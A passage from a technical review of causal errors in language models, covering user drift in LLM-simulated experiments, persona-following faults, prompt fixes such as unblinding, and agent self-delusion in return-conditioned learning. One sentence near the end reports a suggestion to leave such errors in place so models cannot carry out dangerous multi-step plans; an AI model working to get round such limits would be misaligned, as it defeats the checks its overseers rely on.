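Adding personas doesn't remove this bias, because the researchers calculate a distance for each persona and then average the distances. More personas only narrow the error band around a number that is too high. The Gemini results, with 5 trials per persona, are therefore hard to compare with the others. The bias is smaller for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, so two models with equal drift can have different measured distances. Shuffling the arm labels and recalculating would show how much distance to expect by chance. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result.

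Refusals can distort the distance in either direction. GPT-OSS-20B often declined to answer personal questions in the film setting, and the researchers recorded those replies as "Unknown". If 90% of the answers in both arms are "Unknown", the distance can't exceed 0.10, even if the remaining answers have nothing in common. This may partly explain why that model seemed to drift so little. If a model refuses more often in one arm than in the other, the distance grows even if no trait has changed.

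A more serious problem is that the treatment could change some of the controls in real people. Someone who has just read a warning about border security may sincerely give terrorism a higher priority, so answers to the priority questions could change even in a perfectly run trial. People might also describe their ideology a little differently. A few minutes of conversation about a novel could affect whether someone reports having heard of it. Race and citizenship are safer controls because a leading statement or film recommendation doesn't change them.

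This matters most for the book results. With Qwen3-30B, the demographic controls differed little between the arms. The control that clearly differed was whether the user had heard of the book, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment itself may affect it. So for that model, the demographic controls, which are less likely to be affected by the treatment, give only weak evidence of drift.

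However, a stable control doesn't rule out drift. If a control depends only on a person's traits, the true distance between the two groups on that control can't be larger than the distance between their full sets of traits. Sampling error aside, the control therefore gives a lower limit on drift, and traits that nobody asked about may have drifted much more. A shifted control doesn't prove that the main result is wrong either. In a simulation, the racial mix might differ between arms without affecting who wants to watch a film. *Negative controls*, a 2023 article on the method's caveats, makes the same point about studies of real patients, and adds that two opposing biases can cancel out in a control.

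The estimated effects changed when Lin and colleagues wrote more traits into the personas, which is the best sign that drift affected the results. If the arms had contained comparable people from the start, the extra traits should have made little difference. A longer persona can also change a model's answers for other reasons, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### Choices that shift when the reported trait doesn't

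Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, change one stated trait and test whether an unrelated choice changes. For example, they describe a user who either likes or dislikes risk, and offer a choice between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one that are otherwise alike. In five models with public weights, they avoid the sampling problem by reading the probability of each answer directly. Changing the user's attitude to risk shifted unrelated everyday choices in these five models and in eight others that the researchers could only sample from.

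Such a shift may be realistic, since people who like risk may also like bright colours. So the researchers added a sentence stating that the user had no preference about colour, or about whichever other trait should have stayed fixed. They tested this in 477 artificial decision problems where the first trait should have no effect on the second choice. The probabilities still shifted by more than 15 points in 38% to 76% of the problems, depending on the model.

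In one experiment this changed the estimate of a treatment effect. The simulated user chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund, each with a coloured brochure. The prompt stated that the user had no colour preference and that the colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, users who liked risk were 95 points more likely to choose it than users who disliked risk. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference was 69.5 points. This 25.5-point gap is an average over five models, three of which had large gaps and two of which had gaps that were near zero or slightly negative.

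Two of the models with large gaps correctly reported the user's lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time. Asking simulated people about themselves can therefore miss drift, because a model can give the right answer about a trait and still make choices that don't fit it.

Ren and colleagues also blocked the internal connections through which a model draws on the sentence about risk while it compares the two options. This reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%. The sentence about risk thus seems to affect the comparison directly, without the model first settling on a colour preference. "Filling in unstated traits" describes the pattern in the answers well. The formula with P(X | A, L) relies only on that pattern and doesn't imply that the model contains a complete hidden person.

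### Other faults in simulated people

The two integrals help distinguish drift from other errors in simulated responses, such as flattery, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is speaking. Drift makes the mix of people differ between arms, whereas flattery changes how a given person responds. A simulated respondent who endorses any leading statement will exaggerate its effect even if every trait stays the same. In the immigration survey, flattery could also change the answers about terrorism or gun violence, but it gives the respondent no reason to report a different race.

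The simulated people can vary too little in both arms. If the model writes nearly the same 30-year-old man every time, the arms may be comparable, but the estimate applies only to men like him. Low variety also tends to reduce the total variation distance, so a model can do well on the drift test because its simulated people are all alike.

A persona can also fade or change over a long conversation, whichever treatment the person receives. Researchers call this persona drift, which is easily confused with user drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that repeating the full persona during the conversation makes it more stable, but that a stable persona may still be inaccurate.

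*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) describes a different fault in its simulations, where attitudes and behaviour go together more closely than they do in people. A simulated person who comes to approve of exercise would therefore be too likely to start exercising. More realistic answers overall did not lead to more accurate estimates of treatment effects.

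Sometimes a model reasons about a situation differently from the people in it. Kong and colleagues simulated a crowdfunding experiment in which inventors could promise investors a bonus if a project failed to get funded. The promise costs more for a bad project, so offering it can signal that a project is good. Human participants funded good projects more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when the researchers assigned it at random. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, because its simulated investors treated the bonus as extra money and drew no conclusion about quality. Telling the model how the experiment worked corrected the grocery curve but not this result, so confusion about the design can't fully explain it.

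*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that simulations fail to reproduce effects that the same models predict correctly when asked directly. It attributes this to errors that models make in turning social knowledge into action, and says these errors grow as simulated people interact. Drift in who is simulated could produce a similar gap, because a direct question about an effect is clearly about an intervention, while a role-play prompt leaves this unclear.

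Simulated experiments can still come out right despite these faults. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen reproduced the results of seven out of nine laboratory experiments in operations management, while the 7-billion version failed on six. A result counted as reproduced if the hypothesis tests came out as they had with people. A simulation can pass such a test despite drift, as long as the drift doesn't reverse or cancel the effect. In the example of the slightly useful app, the simulation would correctly show that the app helps but would overstate the benefit more than sixfold.

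## Repairing the prompt

Researchers have tried two ways of rewording the prompt to prevent drift. One is to specify more of the person's traits, which leaves fewer for the model to infer from the treatment. The other is to tell the model that the treatment is assigned at random, which makes clear that the question is about an intervention. Both have improved results in some tests, but neither makes a simulation equivalent to a trial.

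### Facts that change the decision

Adding traits resembles back-door adjustment, and it would work perfectly for the coaching app if the prompt stated whether each person was motivated.

Gui and Toubia tried this with their simulated shoppers. For each product, they had GPT-4o-mini invent 500 customers without giving it a price, and then showed those same customers every price. The demand curve moved closer to the human one but still differed.

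Adding a fact to the prompt can change a simulated choice, because the model generates the choice from that text. When statisticians adjust for a trait, people have already made their choices, so the adjustment can't affect them. In a simulation, a shopper who might never have looked at the rival brand now sees its price. Psychologists use the word focalism for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

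The regular price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, for example, was $8.26, and Gui and Toubia added a sentence to the prompt giving a rival brand the same price. The 500 simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola at any price up to $8.26 and refused it at any higher price, so the demand curve became a single step. Real customers differ in how much they like the brand, and many don't check the alternatives. Giving each simulated customer a different rival price could have smoothed the curve, but the simulation would no longer have described one particular shop.

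They also measured how accuracy changes as a persona becomes more detailed, using an existing survey of more than 2,000 people who had answered the same grocery questions and many questions about themselves. The error is the average gap between the simulated and real probabilities of buying, across all products and prices.

| Facts in the persona | Latest addition | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics, religion and politics | 0.225 |
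| 15 | How easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Patience about money | 0.099 |
| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Loss aversion, financial literacy and numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Decision style and environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism may explain why the error rises again. But they added the facts in a fixed order, so the number of facts and their content changed together. Almost all the improvement came from one fact directly relevant to shopping, and the fact about risk aversion might have raised the error wherever it appeared in the list. The error also reflects more than the response to price. If simulated shoppers are too reluctant to buy at every price, the error is large even if they respond to price changes correctly.

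Other evidence on detailed personas is mixed. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that adding facts about individual participants hardly improved predictions of their behaviour in psychology experiments, with standardised effects between −0.02 and 0.02. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that rich profiles based on real people reduce the influence of a model's own tendencies. Both papers concern how closely simulated people resemble real ones, and detail could improve that resemblance while still leaving different people in the two arms.

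### Drawing traits from both arms

Lin and colleagues use added traits specifically to make the arms comparable. Their procedure treats the simulation as an observational study in which the researcher can keep asking for more variables:

1. Run both arms many times with the current persona, and ask the outcome question and the negative control questions in separate branches.
2. Calculate the total variation distance between the arms for each persona, and average the distances. Stop if the average is below a chosen threshold.
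3. Otherwise, ask the simulated people in both arms about further traits, such as income or religion.
4. For each persona, pool the answers from both arms, pick one at random and write it into the persona for both arms.
5. Start new conversations with the longer persona and repeat.

Step 4 draws the new traits L′ from an equal mixture of the two arms:

L′ ~ ½ P(L′ | A = 1, L) + ½ P(L′ | A = 0, L)

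In the coaching app experiment, 80% of the simulated people in one arm would report being motivated, compared with 20% in the other. Drawing the trait from only one arm would give the whole experiment that arm's proportion of motivated people. Drawing it equally from both arms makes 50% of the personas motivated. Each persona keeps its trait in both arms, so the apparent effect of 24 points disappears.

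Lin and colleagues chose equal weights to imitate a trial that assigns each treatment with equal probability, but the way a trial divides its participants doesn't affect what they were like beforehand. The mixture matches the population in the example only because half of the population uses the app. Suppose instead that 16% of motivated people and 4% of the others use it. As before, 80% of app users are motivated, but now about 47% of non-users are, so 63% of the personas in the equal mixture are motivated. The arms are comparable, but they represent the wrong population. If the app raised exercise by 10 points among motivated people and did nothing for the rest, the simulation would give an average effect of 6.3 points instead of 5.

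The researchers added only two traits per round because long personas cost more to run and can make a model less reliable, and each fixed trait may narrow the range of people simulated. They started with region, income, education, marital status and two questions about religion, then moved on to 20 questions a language model had written specifically for the experiment, such as which cable news network the person watches.

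In the immigration survey, the distance between the arms fell overall across the rounds. For several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, then fell when they added religion and kept falling with the targeted questions. Lin and colleagues compare the early rise to a known problem in statistics, where adjusting for only some confounders can increase bias. For example, if two confounders push an estimate in opposite directions, adjusting for only one exposes the full influence of the other.

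Results were less consistent when simulated users discussed a book or film with a chatbot. The distance fell clearly for Gemma 4 31B with both books and films, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 4B with books, and for the two versions of Qwen3 with films. It hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects shifted during the early rounds and then settled, but Lin and colleagues do not take this as proof that the bias was gone. The overall mix of simulated people also sometimes changed from round to round, even as the two arms became more alike.

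A falling distance can also overstate the improvement. Once a persona includes the person's news network and view of government, the model may give nearly the same answer about party every time, which reduces the part of the distance due to chance. With 30 trials in each arm, that part averages 0.10 when two answers are equally likely and about 0.04 when the model gives one of them 95% of the time. The measured distance can therefore fall by more than half without any change in drift.

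Some of the added questions raise a different problem, because back-door adjustment requires traits that the treatment can't affect. Lin and colleagues asked for the new traits after the simulated person had read the statement about immigration. One question was whether US borders are secure, and another was how immigration affects the local economy. The statement could change a real person's answers to these questions. Holding those answers the same in both arms would then remove part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure.

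Asking a model to invent the missing traits can also distort the population. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive as models supplied more of the detail. They often included words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. If both arms of a simulated experiment consist of such personas, the arms may be comparable but still give a poor estimate of the effect on other people.

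### People with no preference

Many people have no particular view on whatever a researcher wants to hold fixed. Saying in the prompt that a simulated user has no such view often fails to hold it fixed, as Ren and colleagues found when they changed a user's attitude to risk and the user's choice of colour changed too.

Stating a definite preference works much better. With one, at most 3.6% of the artificial decision problems used by Ren and colleagues had a shift of more than 15 points, and for some models none did, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% under a statement of no preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. They found it again with 160 newly written questions, where 51% to 81% of choices shifted under a statement of no preference. An indifferent user passes if the choice probabilities stay the same when the attitude to risk changes, even if the colours aren't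 chosen equally often.

A definite preference seems to work by overpowering the unwanted influence. The researchers measured how strongly each sentence pushed the model towards one option, using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities. On the colour questions, a definite preference pushed by 6 to 37 units, depending on the model. A 3-unit shift from the attitude to risk, centred on even odds, would move an option's probability from 18% to 82%. If the preference adds 6.2 units, the same shift moves the probability only from 99.1% to 99.95%. A statement of no preference adds almost nothing to either side, so the attitude to risk can still decide the outcome.

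In the simulated investment experiment, the random brochure colours changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points on average, with changes ranging from −3.2 to +53.6 points across models. Averaging the results from both colour arrangements didn't fully solve the problem. For OLMo-2-32B, the estimated effect was 99 points without colours but 71 points after averaging.

Longer prompts didn't reliably help. With detailed backstories, choices still shifted in 40.5% to 71.1% of the decision problems, and telling models to ignore the brochure colours left large gaps. Ren and colleagues tried several instructions on GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 in 31 cases where a persona had clearly influenced other answers. A plain instruction not to let the trait affect unrelated choices worked in 5 cases. An instruction that limited the trait to decisions about risk or money and described the person's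 tastes as ordinary and understated worked in 23, but largely by giving the person a preference.

A researcher can hold a trait steady by inventing a definite opinion for someone who has none, but this changes the population and can weaken the effect under study. When Qwen3-32B simulated users with a definite preference for the more muted option, the effect of the trait under study on the choices it should influence fell to 82% of its original size. Ren and colleagues varied a person's traits, so their results may not fully apply to outside events such as a price rise.

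### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia propose making the question clearer instead of describing the person more fully. They define a prompting strategy as a rule s that assigns a prompt to every question a researcher might ask. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers get the same prompt:

s(q₁) = s(q₂), although a₁ ≠ a₂

The prompt about a $5 product could be read as a question about an intervention or an observation. Adding detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has read an article about sugar and sees Coke at $4.99, with its sugar content and a soda tax on display. The prompt doesn't specify whether the researcher is varying the price, the article or the sugar label, so it is unclear which effect they are asking about.

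The proposed solution is unblinding, which means describing the experiment to the model. The new prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, with every price equally likely. It also explains that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation, so the simulated customer remains blind. Unblinding reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% across OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including some that reason before answering.

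They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means training it further on chosen data. They divided the 40 products into four groups, trained the model on people's answers about three groups and tested it on the fourth. In a second version, they added 10,000 Amazon purchase records, which include no cases where somebody decided against buying. The table gives the error for each combination of training data and test prompt:

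| Training | Test prompt for a customer | Test prompt describing the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, customer prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, experiment described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, customer prompt | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, experiment described for the survey | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The untuned model did very badly with the customer prompt. Answering 50% every time would have kept the error to at most 0.50. Describing the experiment reduced the error by a quarter, but fine-tuning on human answers reduced it much more. With fine-tuning on the survey alone, describing the experiment in both training and testing reduced the error further, from 0.134 to 0.113.

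Describing the experiment mattered most when the Amazon records were in the training data. With the customer prompt throughout, adding those records raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233. Describing the experiment only at the test stage lowered it to 0.126. This is a practical example of the problem with mixing trial records and everyday records, which a model can tell apart if they are labeled.

Clarifying a question doesn't supply the information needed to answer it. A model that has only the coaching-app records, which omit motivation, can't work out the app's effect, even if the prompt specifies that a coin flip decides who gets the app. It also needs information such as general knowledge about motivation or data from an experiment. Researchers can, for example, fine-tune the model on experimental data or statistically correct the simulated effects using human results.

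### What else changed in the prompt

Gui and Toubia's new prompt mentions randomisation, but it also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer will do. The improvement could come from the new role, the description of the experiment or both.

There is evidence that the role a prompt gives a model matters by itself. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The models either answered as a person from a given country or predicted how such a person would answer, and neither prompt mentioned an experiment. Prediction reduced the average distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match, from 0.313 to 0.270 for GPT-5.4, from 0.309 to 0.291 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.297 to 0.283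 for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed about the same. Gemini gave usable answers to fewer questions when predicting, so its two figures don't cover exactly the same questions.

These results make the role a plausible cause of the improvement in the grocery experiment, but they concern opinions rather than treatment effects, so they can't show how much the role contributed. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that asking for a prediction changes the task the model is solving.

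The price range is another possible cause. The range in Gui and Toubia's prompt is centered on the product's regular price. It gives the model a basis for classifying an offer as cheap or expensive, and less reason to treat a price of zero as a mistake. This information would help even if the word "randomly" had no effect on the model's output.

The fine-tuning results have a similar complication. The Amazon records always came with the customer prompt. When the survey answers came with the expert prompt, the two sources had different labels, so the model could have learned to separate them without understanding randomisation. An arbitrary tag on each source might have worked too.

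A better comparison would change one element at a time. It could test the customer and expert prompts with and without the statement about randomisation, giving the same price range in all four. Repeating the questions about the last price paid and the rival's price would show whether drift had fallen. Gui and Toubia's comparison measures only how closely the simulated purchases match the human ones.

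### When a model recognises the study

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of groups and societies, gives the opposite advice about what a model should know. It recommends that simulated people know neither the hypothesis nor the design of the experiment, because a model might recognise a famous study and act out the expected result. Given only the instructions from these simulations, six recent models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier check of 39 papers, older models did so in 50.8% of cases. The two samples differ, but the increase suggests that hiding a well-known design is getting harder.

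*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that simulated subjects showed some classic psychological effects only when the prompt named the experiment. Naming a study in the prompt can therefore make a simulation look more accurate because the model has memorized the published result.

Gui and Toubia's prompt explains how the treatment is assigned without revealing the expected result. Withholding the result helps less for something like grocery prices, because any economics textbook shows demand falling as the price rises. An expert forecaster could therefore produce a sensible curve without simulating anyone. Results that surprised experts, or that nobody has published yet, would make a harder test.

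In all four models that Kong and colleagues tested, describing the experiment was enough for the grocery task. Strategic games such as the crowdfunding one also required the prompt to guide the model's reasoning, although models with stronger reasoning needed less guidance. Such guidance can easily give away the answer. By the standards of *The PIMMUR Principles*, 50.6% of the prompts in the audit already imposed constraints that determined the outcome.

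## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

In the simulations described so far, an experimenter writes the treatment into the prompt. A language model working as an agent writes its own actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and then conditions on both the action and its result when it generates the next action. In the training data, people's actions are often evidence of something they knew, but a model's own action can't be evidence of a fact the model didn't have when it acted. If the model treats its own actions like those in the training data, it mistakes its guesses for evidence about the world, an error that researchers call self-delusion.

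### A prize or a frog

*Shaking the foundations* explains the error with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The records leave out what the expert was told.

Every record ends with a prize, which is in box 1 in half the records and in box 2 in the other half. The model predicts the expert perfectly. Given a record in which the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

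Now the model plays the game itself, imitating the expert by sampling a box from its learned distribution. It is equally likely to pick either box. If it picks box 1, it conditions on this pick as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is one half. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what is inside. After an expert has acted, Bayes' rule gives the belief

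P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If the model made the choice itself, the correct belief is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. Before anyone looks inside, this factor is the only evidence. It is 1 for the box that the model picked and 0 for the other, so conditioning produces certainty. Without it, the belief stays at one half, and so does the chance of a prize:

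P(prize | do(a)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is back-door adjustment, with the location of the prize as the confounder. It depends on correct causal assumptions. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model's certainty would be justified.

### How the error builds up

An agent usually takes many actions while the hidden fact stays the same. To imitate the expert correctly, it has to treat all its past actions as interventions:

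P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ_θ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, a₁, …, aₜ, o₁, …, oₜ) P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

The first factor in the sum is what the expert would do next if θ were true. The second is the agent's belief about θ, which it updates only on the observations. The agent can therefore learn about θ from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

A simple way to sample from this formula is to draw one θ from the current belief and do what the expert would do if that θ were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for earning rewards while still learning which actions earn them. An agent that conditions on its own actions in effect follows the same two steps, but it draws from a belief that its earlier actions have distorted.

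*Shaking the foundations* illustrates the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is a little erratic, playing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert happens to start with machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best one changes as follows:

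| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After winning nothing | 33% | 8% |

Losing on machine 3 should make the model doubt that machine, but the model that conditions on its own choice ends up more confident in it than it started. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best. Each losing play therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, and a second loss would raise the probability to 50%.

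The paper shows three runs of 20 plays for each method. With conditioning, one run stayed on a wrong machine for 19 of the 20 plays, another mostly played a different wrong machine, and the third found the best one. With interventions, all three runs ended up mostly playing the best machine. These runs are only an illustration, and they are more repetitive than the stated probabilities would normally produce, since even a model that was certain about a machine should play it only 60% of the time.

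### When the problem disappears

If the model's context reveals the hidden fact, conditioning on the model's action and intervening on it give the same prediction. For example, if the context includes "the prize is in box 2" before the model chooses a box, the choice adds no information about where the prize is. Often the fact doesn't have to be stated, because the rest of the context implies it.

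Later observations can also help if they are informative enough. If the best slot machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would be 19 times as likely on a bad machine as on the best. That outweighs the factor of six from the model's own choice, so a loss would reduce the odds in favour of the losing machine by about two-thirds. The model would still overestimate those odds, but it would soon switch to another machine.

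In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such a text usually know who the author is, so the model may go on to treat its guess as a fact. This problem wouldn't arise if the prompt included the paper's title page.

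In user drift, a treatment in the prompt changes who the model simulates. This involves the same mistaken inference, except that the experimenter takes the action instead of the model.

### Teaching with an expert on hand

*Shaking the foundations* proposes a way to train a model to treat its actions as interventions. In each training game, chance sets the hidden fact, and the expert sees it but the model doesn't. Every step then goes like this:

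1. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take, samples one of these actions and carries it out.
2. The expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that action. This is the counterfactual error signal, because it concerns an action that the expert didn't get to take. The expert's answer doesn't enter the model's context.
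3. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that response. This is the factual error signal.

In the box game, half of the model's picks would reveal a frog, so the model would learn from the factual signal that its chance of a prize is one half. If the game had a second round with the same boxes, the model would also learn from the expert's answers to switch after finding a frog. The paper proves that a flexible enough model with perfect training learns the interventional probabilities for both actions and observations.

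The method requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to any situation the model reaches. Recordings of experts aren't enough. If the model opens box 1 in training and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens after box 1 is opened. Another recording that begins with box 1 may come from a game with the prize in a different place, so even having every possible sequence on file wouldn't help. In 2021 the researchers described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

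Conversation adds a difficulty because the model has to treat a word differently depending on who wrote it. Three words with two possible values each give 8 possible histories, or 64 if each word can also be either an observation or an intervention.

### Asking for a good result

People can also condition a model on the outcome they want. A Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from records of situations, actions and total reward (the return). The user specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with such returns in the records.

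Imagine 2,000 people with $10 each. Half buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000. The others put the money into an account that turns it into $11. If a user asks for the actions of someone who ended up with $5,000, a model that has learned these records will always buy a ticket, since nobody gets $5,000 by saving. That is what the past winners did, but a ticket is worth only $5 on average, less than half of the $11 from saving. Asking for $5,000 selects people who bought a ticket and were lucky, and the model can copy only the purchase.

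*Shaking the foundations* treats this as a form of self-delusion, because the user's choice of a goal isn't evidence that conditions will be favourable. The same error can happen when someone describes a future success in a prompt and asks the model how it came about.

Even a modest target can mislead. In an example from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, a safe option always pays 1. A gamble also pays 1 half of the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The records contain the two options equally often, along with a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. A model asked for a return of 1 chooses the safe option two-thirds of the time and the first gamble one-third of the time. On average it gets

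2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data doesn't change this figure. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target doesn't change how the environment behaves. The lottery doesn't meet this requirement because, among people who ended up with $5,000, every ticket wins.

Their remedy, called ESPER, trains a neural network to sort the recorded runs into groups so that a run's group does not indicate how lucky it was. It then replaces each run's return with the average for its group. ESPER would label ticket buyers $5 and savers $11, so a user who asked for $11 would get a saver. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. With the best choice of target, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for conditioning on the return itself. Increasing the training data from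 5% of the five million steps to all of them did not improve return conditioning. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions only on the parts of the future that the agent's actions control.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which return conditioning finds a nearly optimal course of action. The environment must be almost deterministic, the requested return must occur in the records, and the target must decrease as the agent collects rewards. Even in a fully deterministic environment, the method may need an enormous number of records, because a return that only good play can achieve may almost never occur in them.

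### Why imitating success still helps

One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples also shows how useful conditioning can be. Suppose people take a good action in 1% of cases, and it succeeds 99% of the time. In the other 99% of cases they take a bad action, which succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of all successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each one half of the time. It succeeds in 50% of cases, which is far below the possible 99% but far above the 2% in the records.

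Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this kind of improvement is general. When the outcome is either success or failure, exact conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each action by its success rate divided by the overall success rate. The result is never worse than the original behaviour, and the gain depends on how much the success rates differ. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the overall success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

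The lottery doesn't contradict this result, since buying a ticket is the best way to end up with $5,000. The problem comes from using a high return as a proxy for a good average. Russo illustrates this with 99 volatile options that average 0.5 and one reliable option that averages 0.9. A moderately high threshold for success picks out the reliable option, but a very high one favours the volatile options and lowers the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the problem as choosing actions for their best outcomes rather than for their average.

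Russo's guarantee also assumes that whoever produced the records acted only on recorded information, but the expert in the box game used information that was not recorded. Every recorded game is a success, so conditioning on success changes nothing, and the imitator still wins half as often as the expert.

*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot-control model that conditions on something less dependent on luck than the total return. The model takes as an extra input whether an action had a positive advantage, meaning that it led to a better result than the robot could normally expect in that situation. The method first trains a separate model on recorded runs to estimate these advantages (*ExToken*, 2026). A good estimate averages out luck, but a poor one may still reward a lucky action.

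### Retraining on the model's own behaviour

Douglas and colleagues study self-delusion and a related error they call predictor-policy incoherence. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A model trained on many players' games uses each move to infer who is playing and predict what they will do later. When the model itself plays, it may avoid a good opening because most people who used it went on to play badly.

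Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half of the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time:

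P(diamond | win) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

After a first diamond, this model would always choose two more and win. But its first move reflects how the random players continued, not how the model itself would.

The researchers measure incoherence by how much a policy π would still change if someone conditioned it on success again:

κ(π) = Σ_s KL( P_π(a | s, success) ‖ π(a | s) )

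The sum is over all situations s, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the model keeps retraining on its own successful games, κ shrinks towards zero and the policy approaches the best possible one, provided every action had a nonzero probability at the start. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the share of first moves that are diamonds goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

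Retraining also removes self-delusion. The expert's action depends on a hidden fact θ, so in the expert's records the result of an action is an average over θ with weights P(θ | a). The model acts without knowing θ, so in its own records P(θ | a) = P(θ), and the average is the interventional one, as in a randomised trial.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that opens when 15 switches match a code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened soon after they set the last switches. A small model trained on their games predicted the same success for its own attempts. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, labelling the failures as failures.

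| | Gap between predicted and true chance of success (KL) | Found the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Further training made the model much better at estimating its chances of opening the lock but barely better at opening it, since it still didn't know the five changing digits. The expert games did help, though, by teaching it the ten fixed digits.

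In a second experiment, researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and conditioned it on winning against an opponent who moved at random. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first, counting a draw as half a win. The measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a decline only in the long run, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that lower incoherence explains the better play.

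Retraining needs no expert and no access to the hidden fact, which makes it much more practical than the method with two error signals. But the results must come from the actual game. If the model that learned the box game wrote both its pick and the contents of the box, every game would end with a prize, and retraining on those games would reinforce the delusion. Keeping only the successful games would affect its predictions in a similar way, because the data would again contain no frogs.

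Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers could deliberately leave such errors in place so that a model can't carry out dangerous plans that take many steps. This would probably mean giving up much of the training that makes models useful as agents.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own actions and rewards those that lead to good results, so it should have some of the same benefits. Russo proves that when the reward is simply success or failure, REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is equivalent to conditioning on success in small steps and collecting new runs from the updated model after each step.

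Text also suits conditioning on success, because each word the model generates enters the text unchanged. Russo shows that when the environment has no randomness, closely imitating successful texts is enough to reproduce their success rate. An agent that searches the web or negotiates with a customer lacks this advantage, because the replies it gets may depend on chance.

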